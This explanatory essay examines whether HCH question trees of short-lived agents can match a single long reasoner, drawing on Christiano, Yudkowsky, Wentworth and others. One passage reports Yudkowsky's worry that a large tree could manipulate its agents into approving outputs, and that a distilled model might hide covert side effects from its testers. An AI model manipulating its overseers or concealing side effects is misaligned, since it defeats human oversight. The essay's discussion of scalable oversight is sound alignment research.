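# Can many agents answering sub-questions match one agent that reasons at length?

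## Two ways to spend more thought on a question

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people or machines can do hard thinking by splitting it into small, self-contained sub-questions. It comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers and users intend. A person who has to judge the work of an AI system more capable than herself will often lack the knowledge or time to do it well. If she could think about that work for a thousand years, her judgment would presumably be much better. Since that is impossible, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others proposed substituting a very large number of people, or of AI models that imitate people, who each work briefly on a piece of the question and return an answer. Researchers have argued since at least 2018 about whether this substitute would work well.

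A *long reasoner* is one agent that works on a question from start to finish and keeps everything it learns. A *short-lived agent* works on one sub-question for a fixed short time, answers it, and keeps nothing afterwards. Short-lived agents form a *question tree* when they can ask other agents sub-questions, and those agents can do the same. An agent's *context* is everything it has in view while it works. A *message* is the text one agent passes to another, and it is all the receiver learns of the sender's work.

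### One multiplication, done twice

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a research organisation that has tested factored cognition in experiments, uses the example question "What is 351 × 5019?" A long reasoner might start by multiplying 5,019 by 300 to get 1,505,700. She may then notice that 5,019 is close to 5,000 and change her method, adding 351 × 5,000 = 1,755,000 to 351 × 19 = 6,669 to get 1,761,669. She still has her earlier working and can finish it to check the answer.

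In the question tree, the top agent asks "What is 300 × 5,019?" and "What is 50 × 5,019?" The agent that receives the first question may ask another agent for 3 × 5,019 and put two zeros on the end. It does not know that another agent is multiplying the same number by 50, and it cannot propose a better split because it has never seen the 351. It does no further work after it answers. The top agent receives 1,505,700 and 250,950, adds the one remaining 5,019, and also gets 1,761,669.

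Multiplication can be split into sub-questions because each part is short to state and an exact rule combines the parts. Ought's list of tasks that people would actually want done includes explaining why a character in a book acted as he did and writing a paper that substantially advances research on language processing. The dispute is about tasks like these, for which nobody has a comparable rule.

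### Considered judgment and HCH

Christiano at first wanted to define precisely what the "right" answer to a question is, so that a machine could aim at it. In an early post, *Implementing our considered judgment*, he imagines receiving a question Q and spending a few days on it. He has his normal tools, such as programming, experiments and conversation, and also an oracle. He can ask the oracle any other question Q′, and it immediately replies with his considered judgment about Q′, which is what he would have written after going through the same few-day process starting from Q′.

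The definition is circular, and he states it formally. Let J be the oracle, a function from questions to answers, and let R[J] be the function that gives his own answers when he may call J. R[J] should be at least as good as J, since he can consult J as often as he likes. J reflects his considered judgment when J = R[J], that is, when further reflection with J's help changes none of the answers. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if its answers may be random. Chess shows how a circular definition can be useful. To learn whether White wins from some position, he asks the oracle about the position after each possible White move. Each of those questions leads to further ones, until the questions reach checkmates that anyone can recognize. The correct answers there then determine the correct answers to the earlier questions.

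The same idea reappeared under its current name, HCH, in *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), a post first published in January 2016. The name is short for the title. The post describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had access to the machine, so Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. HCH amounts to an idealised question tree in which every agent is the same person. Christiano called it the best way he had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, but added that it had plenty of problems.

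Readers quickly found two problems. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the copies never do any work. A commenter, Vaniver, replied that Hugh needs a policy of answering what he can and splitting what he cannot. For example, Hugh might see that he could prove a conjecture given three lemmas, and ask for each lemma separately. A copy of Hugh then splits the first lemma again, and so on until some copy gets a piece it can prove directly. Vaniver also pointed out that the tree may prove the same lemma thousands of times, because the branches do not see one another.

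The other problem is that the theorem guarantees a solution, but not a good one. In his early post, Christiano considers an answer V that leads anyone who reads it to give V as the answer to their own question. An oracle that always returned V would also satisfy the equation. He thought such an extreme outcome was unlikely. When a commenter on the HCH post raised the same worry, he agreed that the definition has several solutions unless every chain of sub-questions ends, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

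Neither definition mentions a person who thinks for a very long time. People began comparing HCH to such a person to picture what it might achieve, and in 2021 those who used the comparison were still being asked where it came from.

### What the agents may send one another

The basic form takes one question and returns one answer. *Epistemology of HCH*, an essay on how people reason about the idea, says this version is now called "weak HCH". Ought notes that such a tree cannot even sort a list of a million items, because the list would not fit into the first agent's context.

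Ought handles that case with pointers, which are labels that stand for stored data. A message may contain a pointer, and an agent can open it or pass it along unopened. This lets a tree work through a whole book even though no agent sees more than a page. Ought argues that a tree with pointers can in principle carry out any computation, since each agent can perform a single step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

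Strong HCH also lets agents hold longer exchanges. An agent can send a follow-up message to a helper it has already consulted, and the helper resumes from the state in which it stopped. The agent can also pass a reference to that helper to another agent. This restores some of the continuity that short-lived agents were supposed to do without, and a helper that answers a hundred follow-up questions begins to resemble a single agent reasoning at length. The resemblance is weaker with real people, because nobody can save a person's state of mind and restart it later. Ought therefore suggests giving the follow-up to a different worker who reads the first one's notes, though this loses whatever the first worker understood but did not write down.

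Ought also describes an arrangement with no branches. One worker spends fifteen minutes on the problem and leaves notes, the next continues from those notes, and so on. This is the closest short-lived agents come to one long reasoner, and the only difference is that they pass their work on through notes.

Writers do not always say which version of HCH they mean. *Epistemology of HCH* uses the same name for both, though it acknowledges that the difference affects what HCH can do. For instance, the argument that an agent cannot ask what a question meant counts much more against the basic form than against strong HCH.

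### From an ideal to a trained model

No one can run an infinite tree of Hughs, so Christiano proposes approximating it by alternating two steps. *Amplification* makes a more capable system by letting an agent delegate sub-questions to many copies of itself or of a trained model. *Distillation* trains one model to directly produce the answers that the amplified system reaches slowly. The textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes the two steps as a loop in which the amplified system supplies better training signals and the model trained on them is used in the next round of amplification.

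Suppose the model begins as an imitation of Hugh working alone. Hugh with many copies of it makes a tree two levels deep. Distillation turns this tree into a single model, and Hugh with copies of the new model is in effect a tree three levels deep. If every round of training were perfect, the process would approach HCH, but in practice each model also inherits the mistakes of the one before. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, another researcher's reading of Christiano's proposal, concludes that HCH is an upper bound on what the procedure can accomplish when the overseer is human. People debate HCH even though nobody will build it, because if the unlimited tree can't do a task, a trained approximation of it probably can't either.

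### Why the agents are short-lived

Much of the reason is the amount of human time required. Distillation needs a great many questions with good answers. One example of a person thinking for a thousand days, counting all 24 hours of each day, takes as much human time as 144,000 examples of a person thinking for ten minutes. The long examples would also take years to collect, no matter how many people were hired.

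A model can learn from the ten-minute examples and then work for much longer if the later thinking consists of the same kinds of step as the first ten minutes, as it does in long multiplication. But people who have spent years on a problem may think about it differently, and if they do, short examples don't show how. A question tree avoids this problem because no agent has to do more than the examples show. It is unclear whether the tree can reach the answers that years of thought would have produced.

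A separate reason for dividing the work is the hope that small steps would be easier to oversee, which has a precise form and a loose one. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* sets out the precise form. It reads Christiano as fearing that some input, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, might turn an agent against its task. The corrupted agent would pass the input on in its messages, and a larger tree of agents has more places where this could start. The remedy is *low-bandwidth oversight*, which limits each agent to inputs from a set small enough for its designers to check. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. These are roughly the numbers of possible two-word and seven-word phrases with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. An agent limited in this way is equivalent to a lookup table,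 since someone could work out its response to every input in advance.

Under *high-bandwidth oversight*, a person spends between fifteen minutes and a day reading as much of the material as they can. Most people imagine this version, and it is much easier to believe that it could solve hard problems, but a corrupting input could also spread in it. It is therefore a mistake to credit one scheme with both the security of small inputs and the ability of a person who reads for a day. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* warns of a similar mistake, in which readers picture the high-bandwidth version but count Christiano's optimism about the low-bandwidth one in its favour. If high-bandwidth agents fail at a task, low-bandwidth agents will fail too, but success with a day's reading would not show that the work can be cut down to pieces of seven words.

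"Short" has meant anything from fifteen minutes, at Ought, to a few days, in *Implementing our considered judgment*. The length affects what each agent can do as well as the resources it uses. Christiano thought a four-year-old with access to the oracle would still have poor views on political economy, and that his own judgment would not be reasonable either if he had only seconds per question. He hoped a few days were enough for an adult to ask how to approach a question and use the reply. He gave no argument for how much time, between seconds and days, the tree needs to work.

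### Four meanings of "match"

People who ask whether a question tree can match a long reasoner may be asking any of these:

1. Would the tree give the same answers, given unlimited agents?
2. Would it give equally good answers, given unlimited agents?
3. Would it give equally good answers at modest extra cost?
4. Would it give equally good answers at equal budget, with the same total amount of reasoning on both sides?

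It is hardest to check whether the two methods give the same answers. As *Epistemology of HCH* notes, enlightened judgments do not occur in practice, so nobody can compare HCH's output with one. An overseer also doesn't need the answers to be the same, since a tree that reached a different but equally sound verdict on an AI system's work would do just as well.

Most of the theoretical arguments concern whether a tree of agents can match a long reasoner's quality when the number of agents is unlimited. One is the claim that a tree with pointers can carry out any computation, however many agents that takes. Another is an estimate Christiano gave under his HCH post, after a commenter, cousin_it, asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had one day and ten queries. Christiano answered that getting from no calculus to general relativity was in the ballpark, at least with pointers,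 though he said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people, whose days add up to some three million years, so if Christiano is right, the tree succeeds by doing far more work than any long reasoner would. Cousin_it doubted that it would succeed, because one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus.

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes Christiano's aim as an agent about as capable as some known unaligned learning algorithm, with a reasonable overhead in training. The overhead matters because developers will not adopt a safe method that costs a million times more than an unsafe one. Distillation is supposed to limit the overhead, because the trained model answers without running the whole tree. Christiano was unsure that this would be enough. In the HCH post he guessed that the model could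 probably match the underlying algorithm if it learned to maximise a human's evaluation, but probably not if it only predicted what the human would say.

Equal budget is the strictest standard on token use and the easiest to measure. An experimenter can give one language model and a group of them the same number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and count correct answers. The proposals for oversight never required the group to win at equal budget. A group that needs three times the budget to match the single model may still be adequate for checking another system's work.

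Much of the dispute comes from confusing these questions. A defender shows that a tree could in principle carry out any computation, then assumes that a trained system built on the tree would be competitive, without addressing how much computation it would need. A sceptic sees one model beat a group on the same number of tokens and concludes that question trees cannot work, though the comparison doesn't cover a group that may use more tokens.

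## The case that many short-lived agents can match one long reasoner

In early 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that researchers practise supervising AI models that could already outdo the people giving them feedback. In one test she suggested, ordinary people and hedge fund analysts would each train a stock-picking model, with the best available help in splitting up questions. The goal would be for the two models to behave alike.

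In the comments, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted that non-experts could catch up in this way. His example was a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract but knows no law, and a lawyer who knows the law but not what she wants. He expected that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would write a much better one than the two could together. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that the owner could study the relevant law for a year. That is impractical in ordinary life, but he thought iterated amplification, which repeats amplification and distillation, might offer something like it for AI. Wentworth objected that amplification adds more people and doesn't give anyone more time. Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely, and said the hope was that perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the owner could draft as good a contract as the expert could.

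Wentworth then asked where people got the idea that HCH gives the same benefits as a human thinking for a long time, since he saw no reason to expect it. Shah didn't really know, but guessed that he had picked it up from long comment threads between Christiano and others. Cotra gave an example.

### Buying a house with an army of clones

Cotra imagined choosing where to buy a house. She would consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and would care about dozens of features of each neighbourhood, such as safety, walkability and price. If she had a long time, she would check every neighbourhood in turn and pick the best. If she had many clones instead, each could examine one feature of one neighbourhood. Another clone would use the reports on that neighbourhood to judge it overall. Further clones would then compare neighbourhoods in pairs, as in a knockout tournament,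 and report the winner to her.

Suppose there are 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, 20 features per neighbourhood, and every task takes an hour. The clones write 120,000 reports and 6,000 overall judgments, and the tournament takes 5,999 comparisons. That is about 132,000 hours of work, which would take one person 45 years at eight hours a day. The clones work in parallel and finish in fifteen hours, with one hour for the reports, one for the judgments, and thirteen for the tournament's thirteen rounds. The total work is the same, but no clone works for more than an hour.

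Wentworth replied that this assumes problems factor, meaning they split into parts that people can work on separately. Here, a clone would have to be able to judge one feature without knowing about the others.

This assumption is less demanding than it may seem. The value of one feature can depend on another, because the clone making the overall judgment reads all 20 reports. If Cotra minds a long commute less when the schools are good, that clone can allow for it. But each report has to contain whatever the overall judgment will depend on. Suppose one clone reports that the shops are a ten-minute walk away and another reports that there is little crime, but neither mentions that the walk goes through the one underpass where people get robbed. Someone who spent a day in the neighbourhood might well find this out, but the clone making the overall judgment can't learn it from the two reports.

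A long reasoner may also change her mind about what she wants. After thirty cities she might realise that quiet matters to her much more than she had thought, and look at the remaining cities differently. The clones can do the same if the one at the top adds quiet to the list and sends them out again. A defender of the tree can accept the extra round of work. But somebody also has to notice that quiet matters, when every clone who visited a noisy street was there to look into something else.

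House-hunting suits the tree because Cotra can list most of the features before she starts. The list would be much less clear for a contract or a piece of research.

### What has to split, and how capable the tree must be

Cotra accepted Wentworth's description but said that the scheme mainly needs to split one kind of question: "How good is the AI's proposed action?" This is less demanding than splitting every problem. If an AI system drafts the owner's contract, the tree has to work out whether each clause does what she wants and whether the clauses conflict, but it doesn't have to write a better contract. Checking this may still take legal knowledge that none of the agents has at the start.

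Another commenter, Raemon, understood the hope to be that many short thinkers would split up their goals well enough to be comparable to one human thinking for a long time. Christiano confirmed this and added, "We don't know if all will go well." He also thought it unclear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, and saw HCH as a way of making the idea concrete. People who use the comparison tend to assume that the long-lived human keeps good values throughout. Christiano said that this isn't guaranteed for HCH, but it wouldn't be for a person who somehow lived for 10,000 years either. I think this is a fair point in HCH's favour, because sceptics often compare its likely failures with a long reasoner who has none.

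Shah said the comparison with a long reasoner doesn't have to be literally true, and he treated it mostly as an intuition pump. In his view, the argument for safety needs only that a large team of non-experts can together be as capable as an expert. Wentworth found this clearer. He said that talk of a human thinking for a long time picks out one particular way of being capable and suggests a similarity of structure that doesn't exist, and Shah agreed.

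The lower standard is easier to meet, because much of what an expert knows is already in books that the team could consult. It can also be tested, since the team can be compared with real experts but not with a thousand-year thinker. But 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, so Shah's version of the hope has no bearing on the resources required. And matching a human expert may not be enough to oversee an AI system that is better than every human expert. For that, the same step would have to work again, with a team of expert-level agents matching someone more capable than any of them.

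### Christiano's claim that people converge

Christiano made a stronger claim in a 2018 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher who doubted that agents living for a day could develop advanced mathematics. Yudkowsky described a network that plays the board game Go and picks somewhat better moves the longer it runs. Its designers train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, run it onward from there, and repeat. If the original network stops improving, so does this procedure, because the network gets no outside feedback on whether its moves are good. Yudkowsky thought amplification had the same limit, since it relies on people judging their own answers.

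Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. It can do no better because a person with unlimited time and paper could play every agent in the tree, one after another. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected humans, even those with only a short time each, to eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face.

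The agreed part implies that the tree can at best match the long reasoner, but leaves open how close it gets. The case for the tree therefore depends on convergence, for which Christiano offered no detailed argument in the exchange. Settling on an answer is not enough, since a group can settle on a bad one that no member has the time or knowledge to overturn. His claim is limited, though, because "good enough" allows the tree to fall short of the long reasoner, and "the questions we face" leaves out many questions that only a very long reasoner could settle. He described the disagreement as one about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and wanted to resolve it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

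Ought's argument about Turing machines gives firmer support to one part of the claim, that the tree can distribute any method the long reasoner can write down as exact instructions. This may take a great deal of computation when branches depend on one another.

But agents that can together carry out any formal method could also act as the transistors of a computer and run a program for a powerful AI system. The tree would then be as capable as the program, but none of the agents would understand what the program was doing, and their good intentions would not make it safe. Christiano accepted that well-meaning agents can carry out a dangerous computation, and that amplification works only if it can add capability without running such computations. The defender therefore needs methods that can match the long reasoner and that the agents can follow with some understanding.

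### Why the tree can be slow

Distillation makes it unnecessary to run the whole tree for every question. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), the tree produces training examples, so a human working with several copies of a model only has to solve problems better than a single copy could. This group can be slow and inefficient, and in any one round it can be far worse than a long reasoner.

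If the human consults ten copies and training preserves everything the group gained, then after six rounds one model would answer as well as a tree with a million agents on its lowest level, using only the compute needed to run one model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that the model can also take over the human's coordinating role some fixed fraction of the time with effectively the same result.

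Christiano used AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, as a model for this. A slow search tries possible continuations and finds better moves than a neural network suggests on its own. Training then teaches the network to predict some of what the search found, so the next search starts from better suggestions. Over many rounds, the network gains skill that no single search had time to build up.

The comparison is encouraging about speed but less so about quality. The rules of Go determine who has won, and that result corrects the program when its search misjudges a position. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* acknowledges that the questions it considers have no such external measure. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the human combines the answers to sub-questions, so if the human combines them badly, training will produce a model that gives the same bad answer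 faster.

Distillation also has to produce a model that comes fairly close to the efficiency of an ordinary one, although the untrained tree can be arbitrarily inefficient. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed".

### A century of sub-questions

Some people doubt HCH trees because real thinking doesn't seem to consist of splitting up questions. Rafael Harth answered this objection in January 2021, in the last post of the LessWrong series *Factored Cognition*, by comparing an agent with one hour at the top of an HCH tree to a single person who thinks for a hundred years.

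Harth's first example is multiplying 12 by 17 in one's head. Most people can't see the answer at once, so they work out 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, and finally 170 + 34. Similarly, someone choosing a present for a friend who isn't satisfied with a bottle of wine will ask what her hobbies are, or what she has complained about lately. The person with a century and the agent at the top of the tree both work through sub-questions like these, one at a time. The agent doesn't have to plan the whole split in advance and can base each question on all the answers received so far. Harth concluded that the use of sub-questions can't be what separates the two approaches.

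This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that ordinary thought doesn't involve splitting questions. It shows that thinking has parts, but not that separate agents can do them. The person who works out 2 × 17 still remembers the 170 and why she wanted it. Harth did not claim otherwise. He tentatively concluded that the tree would fall well short of the century-long thinker, because agents must put everything they learn into messages and because an agent with an hour can switch between asking and solving only a limited number of times.

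Harth made the second reason precise with a simple model. Suppose each answer increases a thinker's progress by a fraction c of its current level, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it. Starting from 1, her progress after t questions is (1 + c)ᵗ. Say the agent in the tree asks 20 questions in her hour and gains 50% from each, since other agents return full solutions. She ends at about 3,300. The long reasoner spends only five seconds on each question and gains a thousandth as much, 0.05%. She still passes 3,300 after about 16,000 questions, which take her less than a day of her century. The figures are only illustrative, and Harth notes that progress on real problems is much less smooth.

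A defender can answer by induction. If an agent can solve any problem once she has perfect answers to easier ones, then the tree can solve problems of every difficulty, starting from the easiest. Harth accepted this up to a point, but he thought the induction would fail at some level of difficulty, where an agent needs more than her allotted time just to understand the problem well enough to ask useful questions. She could ask other agents what to ask, but he expected finding the right questions to be about as hard as solving the problem.

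The model may underestimate how much a single answer can help. It assumes that an answer's value depends on how much the asker already understands, yet a student with a good textbook can learn in a few months ideas that took mathematicians centuries to develop. The agents in a large subtree might write something similar for the agent above them. That would help if she could absorb it in an hour, but many subjects take months to learn even from a good textbook.

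## The case that they cannot

In their 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky asked Christiano how a question tree could produce an idea that takes longer than a day to learn. He imagined clever agents who know only concrete arithmetic. Each can get as far as understanding algebra in one day, then stops permanently. The limit applies to total running time, so pausing an agent and waking it later, as strong HCH would allow, doesn't extend it. He asked how a system of these agents would ever invent Hessian-free optimisation.

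Hessian-free optimisation trains a neural network by using second derivatives, which describe how the slope of the network's error changes, to decide how to adjust the network's parameters. The full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters, so the method never writes it out and only calculates its effect on particular directions of movement.

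Yudkowsky knew that Hessian-free optimisation had gone out of use. He picked it because it has no obvious everyday counterpart. Someone who knows no calculus can get a feel for a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no comparison that would let such a person use the method in an engineering design. He thought that if one exists, a person without calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

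If an agent in the tree is to understand the method, she has one day to get from arithmetic through algebra and calculus to the method itself, however good the notes from other agents are. If no agent understands it, the agents must be following instructions that produce it anyway. Ought's argument about Turing machines implies that this is possible, but Yudkowsky compared the agents' role to that of an immortal dog trained to operate such a machine. The tree would then be capable enough, but anyone's good intentions might no longer govern what it did.

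A defender might propose a middle position in which many agents each hold part of the understanding, since mathematicians often use theorems they have never proved. But mathematicians know what those theorems state, and an agent who knows only arithmetic can't understand a statement about derivatives. Learning even part of the subject takes longer than the day she has.

The example depends on the agents knowing little at the start. An agent with a mathematics degree could probably learn Hessian-free optimisation in a day from a good explanation. Yudkowsky made his agents ignorant partly because he understood that a realistic version of the scheme would begin with agents less able than an average person. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. Better-educated agents would still have the same difficulty with ideas that take a mathematician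 more than a day to learn, and a tree that oversees very advanced AI would presumably need to handle some of those.

Christiano proposed running an experiment, though not this one, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He believed amplification could do things that looked even harder to him, but first wanted to know what Yudkowsky would count as harder. He did not describe how agents like Yudkowsky's would get from algebra to the method.

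### Good people running a program they do not understand

Yudkowsky once pressed Christiano to say what a large tree would look like before any training compressed it. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, while nobody has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing and perhaps fair.

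The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the people outside receive fluent replies. Searle argued that this produces no understanding of Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese although the man doesn't. But if so, the man has no influence over what the room says. If the room orders a meal, his tastes don't affect the order, because he can't tell that it is ordering one.

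Kind and honest people who operate the parts of a Turing machine are in the same position. Yudkowsky adds that letting them write a different symbol whenever they thought it right wouldn't help. They don't know whether the machine is using Hessian-free optimisation for good or evil, so they can't know which change would improve matters. This objection concerns alignment, and it applies even if the tree is as capable as its defenders hope.

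Christiano replied that he had never assumed that well-meaning parts must make a well-meaning system. He thought that specific optimisation pressures give a system bad aims. The plan is to avoid them by building weak agents without these pressures, combining the agents in a way that adds capability but no bad pressures, and repeating the process. Yudkowsky suspected that the pressures would return as the system grew. A big enough tree might in effect search for whatever outputs its agents approve of, and a search much smarter than the agents could win their approval by manipulating them. Christiano agreed that this would put them "back to square one".

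Distillation adds a further worry, which Yudkowsky illustrated with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. A tester can easily confirm that the program solves the cube, but would find it much harder to confirm that it doesn't also use the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. A model that exactly imitated a trustworthy person would write programs as trustworthy as that person's, but Yudkowsky expected such a model to need more intelligence than the person it imitates. The guarantee of trustworthiness could disappear quickly if the imitation were inexact.

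Christiano also considered exact imitation implausible. He planned to have a smarter overseer examine each model's internal workings for side effects of this kind, and he hoped to produce that overseer by amplification. His answer on alignment therefore depends on the tree being smarter than the model it checks.

### A Go player with nothing to correct it

Yudkowsky used the example of a Go-playing network that eventually stops improving, however long it runs, to argue about the limits of capability. The obvious remedy is an outside score for good moves, which AlphaGo has. Christiano's scheme can't adopt one so easily, because the lack of an outside score is also supposed to keep the system aligned. The people in the tree judge answers by their own standards, so nothing pushes the system towards a goal that isn't theirs. Yudkowsky argued that this protection also restricts the scheme's capability,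 since it can only become as clever as the people inside it could become in the limit.

He was fairly relaxed about that drawback if the people lived long lives. He said a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could still go wrong in various ways, but he believed it "could do nice things". He objected to agents who live for a day, whereas Christiano believed that even people with only a short time converge on good enough answers. Neither of them gave evidence about where such agents would stop improving. The Go example assumes that the network stops improving, so it shows that a system without outside feedback can get stuck, but not whether people who can check one another's proofs would.

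### Work that companies fail to split

Wentworth returned to the subject in August 2022 with a post against schemes that split problems among agents. He said the post was deliberately one-sided and that his considered opinion was kinder. In it, he renamed HCH "the Infinite Bureaucracy". Supporters of HCH say it differs from a real bureaucracy because everyone in it is honestly trying to help. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are also decent people who are honestly trying to help, and their organisations are still incompetent.

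He thought that anyone who had done skilled work at a company with more than a dozen people would already know that people are bad at splitting such work. Besides the lawyer and the business owner, he described a product designer who knows what she wants but little about coding, paired with an engineer who can code but doesn't understand what she wants. He had seen this happen, and had seen a designer who was also a fluent programmer do far better. A customer and a well-meaning mortgage salesman have the same trouble combining what they know. These problems are old and solving them would pay well, he said, yet nobody has a good general solution. He also cited an experiment by Ought in which people worked on a programming puzzle in short relays. A participant told him that progress mostly failed to build up.

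Wentworth gives more evidence in an earlier essay, *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*. A car dealership's marketing department advertises particular cars, but the salespeople don't know which ones when customers call. When the United States invaded Grenada in the 1980s, the army and the marines had incompatible radios, so an officer who needed to reach his counterpart across the island had to find a pay phone and get connected through Fort Bragg in North Carolina. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, intelligence agencies together had all the information they needed to prevent them, but nobody checked a fax in time. Entrepreneurs, managers, investment bankers and property developers all coordinate other people for a living and earn a lot, which suggests to Wentworth that coordination is very scarce.

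These examples are not equally relevant to a question tree. Copies of one person would not be hindered by different languages or incompatible radios. The intelligence agencies are a closer parallel, because a tree can also hold every piece of an answer without any agent seeing them together. The pay of coordinators is weaker evidence because, as a commenter on the essay noted, their work often also requires money, credentials and personal contacts that few people have.

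An engineer who commented on the 2022 post gave an example closer to what a tree would have to do. He agreed that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could. But on his teams, all ten had to explain things to each other constantly, until their understandings of the task largely overlapped. He often sketched algorithms, read laser specifications and worked out what users needed, although he wasn't the best person for any of these jobs. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem was a different algorithm, and someone had to know enough about both to see that. He was sure the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred, each spending a tenth of the time.

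### One sub-problem is enough

Another commenter objected that groups obviously achieve things individuals can't, and that companies keep hiring because the benefits exceed the cost of the bureaucracy. Wentworth agreed that a hundred people can do more in a month than one. They can do at least as much by having one of them do the whole job. But a question tree works only if the group can succeed when each member does no more than a small piece.

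Wentworth also agreed that some problems split very well, such as production lines and competitive markets with many interchangeable products. He was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But a strategy for aligning AI can't be limited to problems that split well. It has to split the whole task, then the parts, and so on down, and Wentworth argued that a single sub-problem that people can't split without missing something crucial could ruin the result.

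Suppose a project contains 500 sub-problems that are too big for one agent, and each has a 99% chance of splitting well, independently of the others. The chance that all of them split well is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. So a scheme can work on nearly every example its designers try and still be almost certain to fail on the project.

The calculation assumes that every sub-problem is essential and that the agents get one attempt at each. In practice, an agent who sees that a split has failed can try another, or find a route that avoids the sub-problem. Cotra's narrower goal of judging an AI's proposed actions might also involve fewer sub-problems than carrying out the work. Wentworth's argument is strongest when failures go unnoticed, because an agent who doesn't know she has missed a crucial consideration has no reason to try again. The designers could also give a sub-problem that can't be split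 to someone with a year to spend on it, but the scheme would then depend on an agent that reasons at length.

These are objections about capability. The people in Wentworth's companies want the right thing and fail to produce it.

### Would copies of one person do better?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime participant in these debates, was sceptical of HCH but thought Wentworth had inferred too much from human organisations. Copies of one person share the same values, whereas the economic theories Dai had studied, which try to explain why firms exist and why markets are inefficient, all depend on people having different interests. The economist Oliver Williamson, for example, gave a central place to opportunism, which he described as "self-interest seeking with guile", though other economists have questioned how much it explains. If such theories assumed a common interest, Dai argued,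 most of the inefficiencies would disappear, and it would be puzzling that large hierarchical firms exist when everyone could work as an independent contractor.

Wentworth read some of the same research and reached a different conclusion. He thought the main obstacle was *credit assignment*, working out which parts of a joint effort caused it to go well or badly. Selfish people make this harder by claiming credit they don't deserve, but it is hard without them too. If a tree of a billion agents gives a wrong answer, somebody has to find the faulty step, and it doesn't help much that all the agents wanted the right answer. Wentworth made a similar point about prices. Prices give people a reason to economise, but people also learn from them how scarce something is, which they would need to know even if they all wanted the same thing.

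A commenter supported him with an example from a shared house early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely, yet they spent hours every week negotiating over takeaways and walks with friends. They then agreed that each person could do as they liked and pay the house one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, a rate based on what an infection would cost the whole household. The arguments mostly stopped because nobody had to explain how much an outing mattered to them anymore.

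Dai accepted that finding out how an action burdens others takes work. But HCH has, in theory, an unlimited supply of free labour, and he asked why this labour and shared values would not be enough. Wentworth replied that groups with nearly shared values already exist. At most of the start-ups he had worked for, which had about twenty people each, hardly anyone tried to game the system, but there were still plenty of coordination problems. He also expected some distortion to remain even among copies of one person, because people tend by reflex to hold back evidence against their own answers and blame others for mistakes, and every copy would share those reflexes.

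The start-ups are good evidence that shared aims don't remove coordination problems, but they had no free labour, so their experience can't settle Dai's question. Free labour also helps only if we judge the quality of the work with unlimited agents. One commenter guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so that a hundred people do the work of ten. A tree of agents that scaled this way would still get faster as it grew, but it would do much worse than one person on the same budget.

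Wentworth had already argued in *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*, which shares several examples with the essay on scarcity, that most of these failures involve no conflict of aims. A reader doubted the word "usually", since people who don't trust one another also share less information. Wentworth answered that most such problems would disappear if the right two or three people talked together for a full day. Agents in a tree can't do this if they have only fifteen minutes each.

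Shah, who was more hopeful than Wentworth, pointed to another difference from human organisations. Companies have to teach their procedures to every new employee, while a tree of copies of one AI model can work out a detailed procedure once and give it to every copy. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if it was the reason to expect success, it should be more central to the proposals, and people should already be testing such procedures on humans. Shah also observed that a hundred rounds of amplification, with two sub-questions per agent, would approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents. This impressed Wentworth less, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow and he saw no reason to expect the trend to reverse at enormous sizes.

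Shah expected a team of Rohin Shahs, given time to get used to a procedure, to do much better than one of him. Wentworth thought a group of John Wentworths would basically do fine, mainly because they wouldn't end up using very many of themselves, and that a small team of them would do far better than he could alone. They agree that small teams of copies help, but disagree about whether the benefit remains when the team is huge and each member has only minutes.

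### Which answers reach the top

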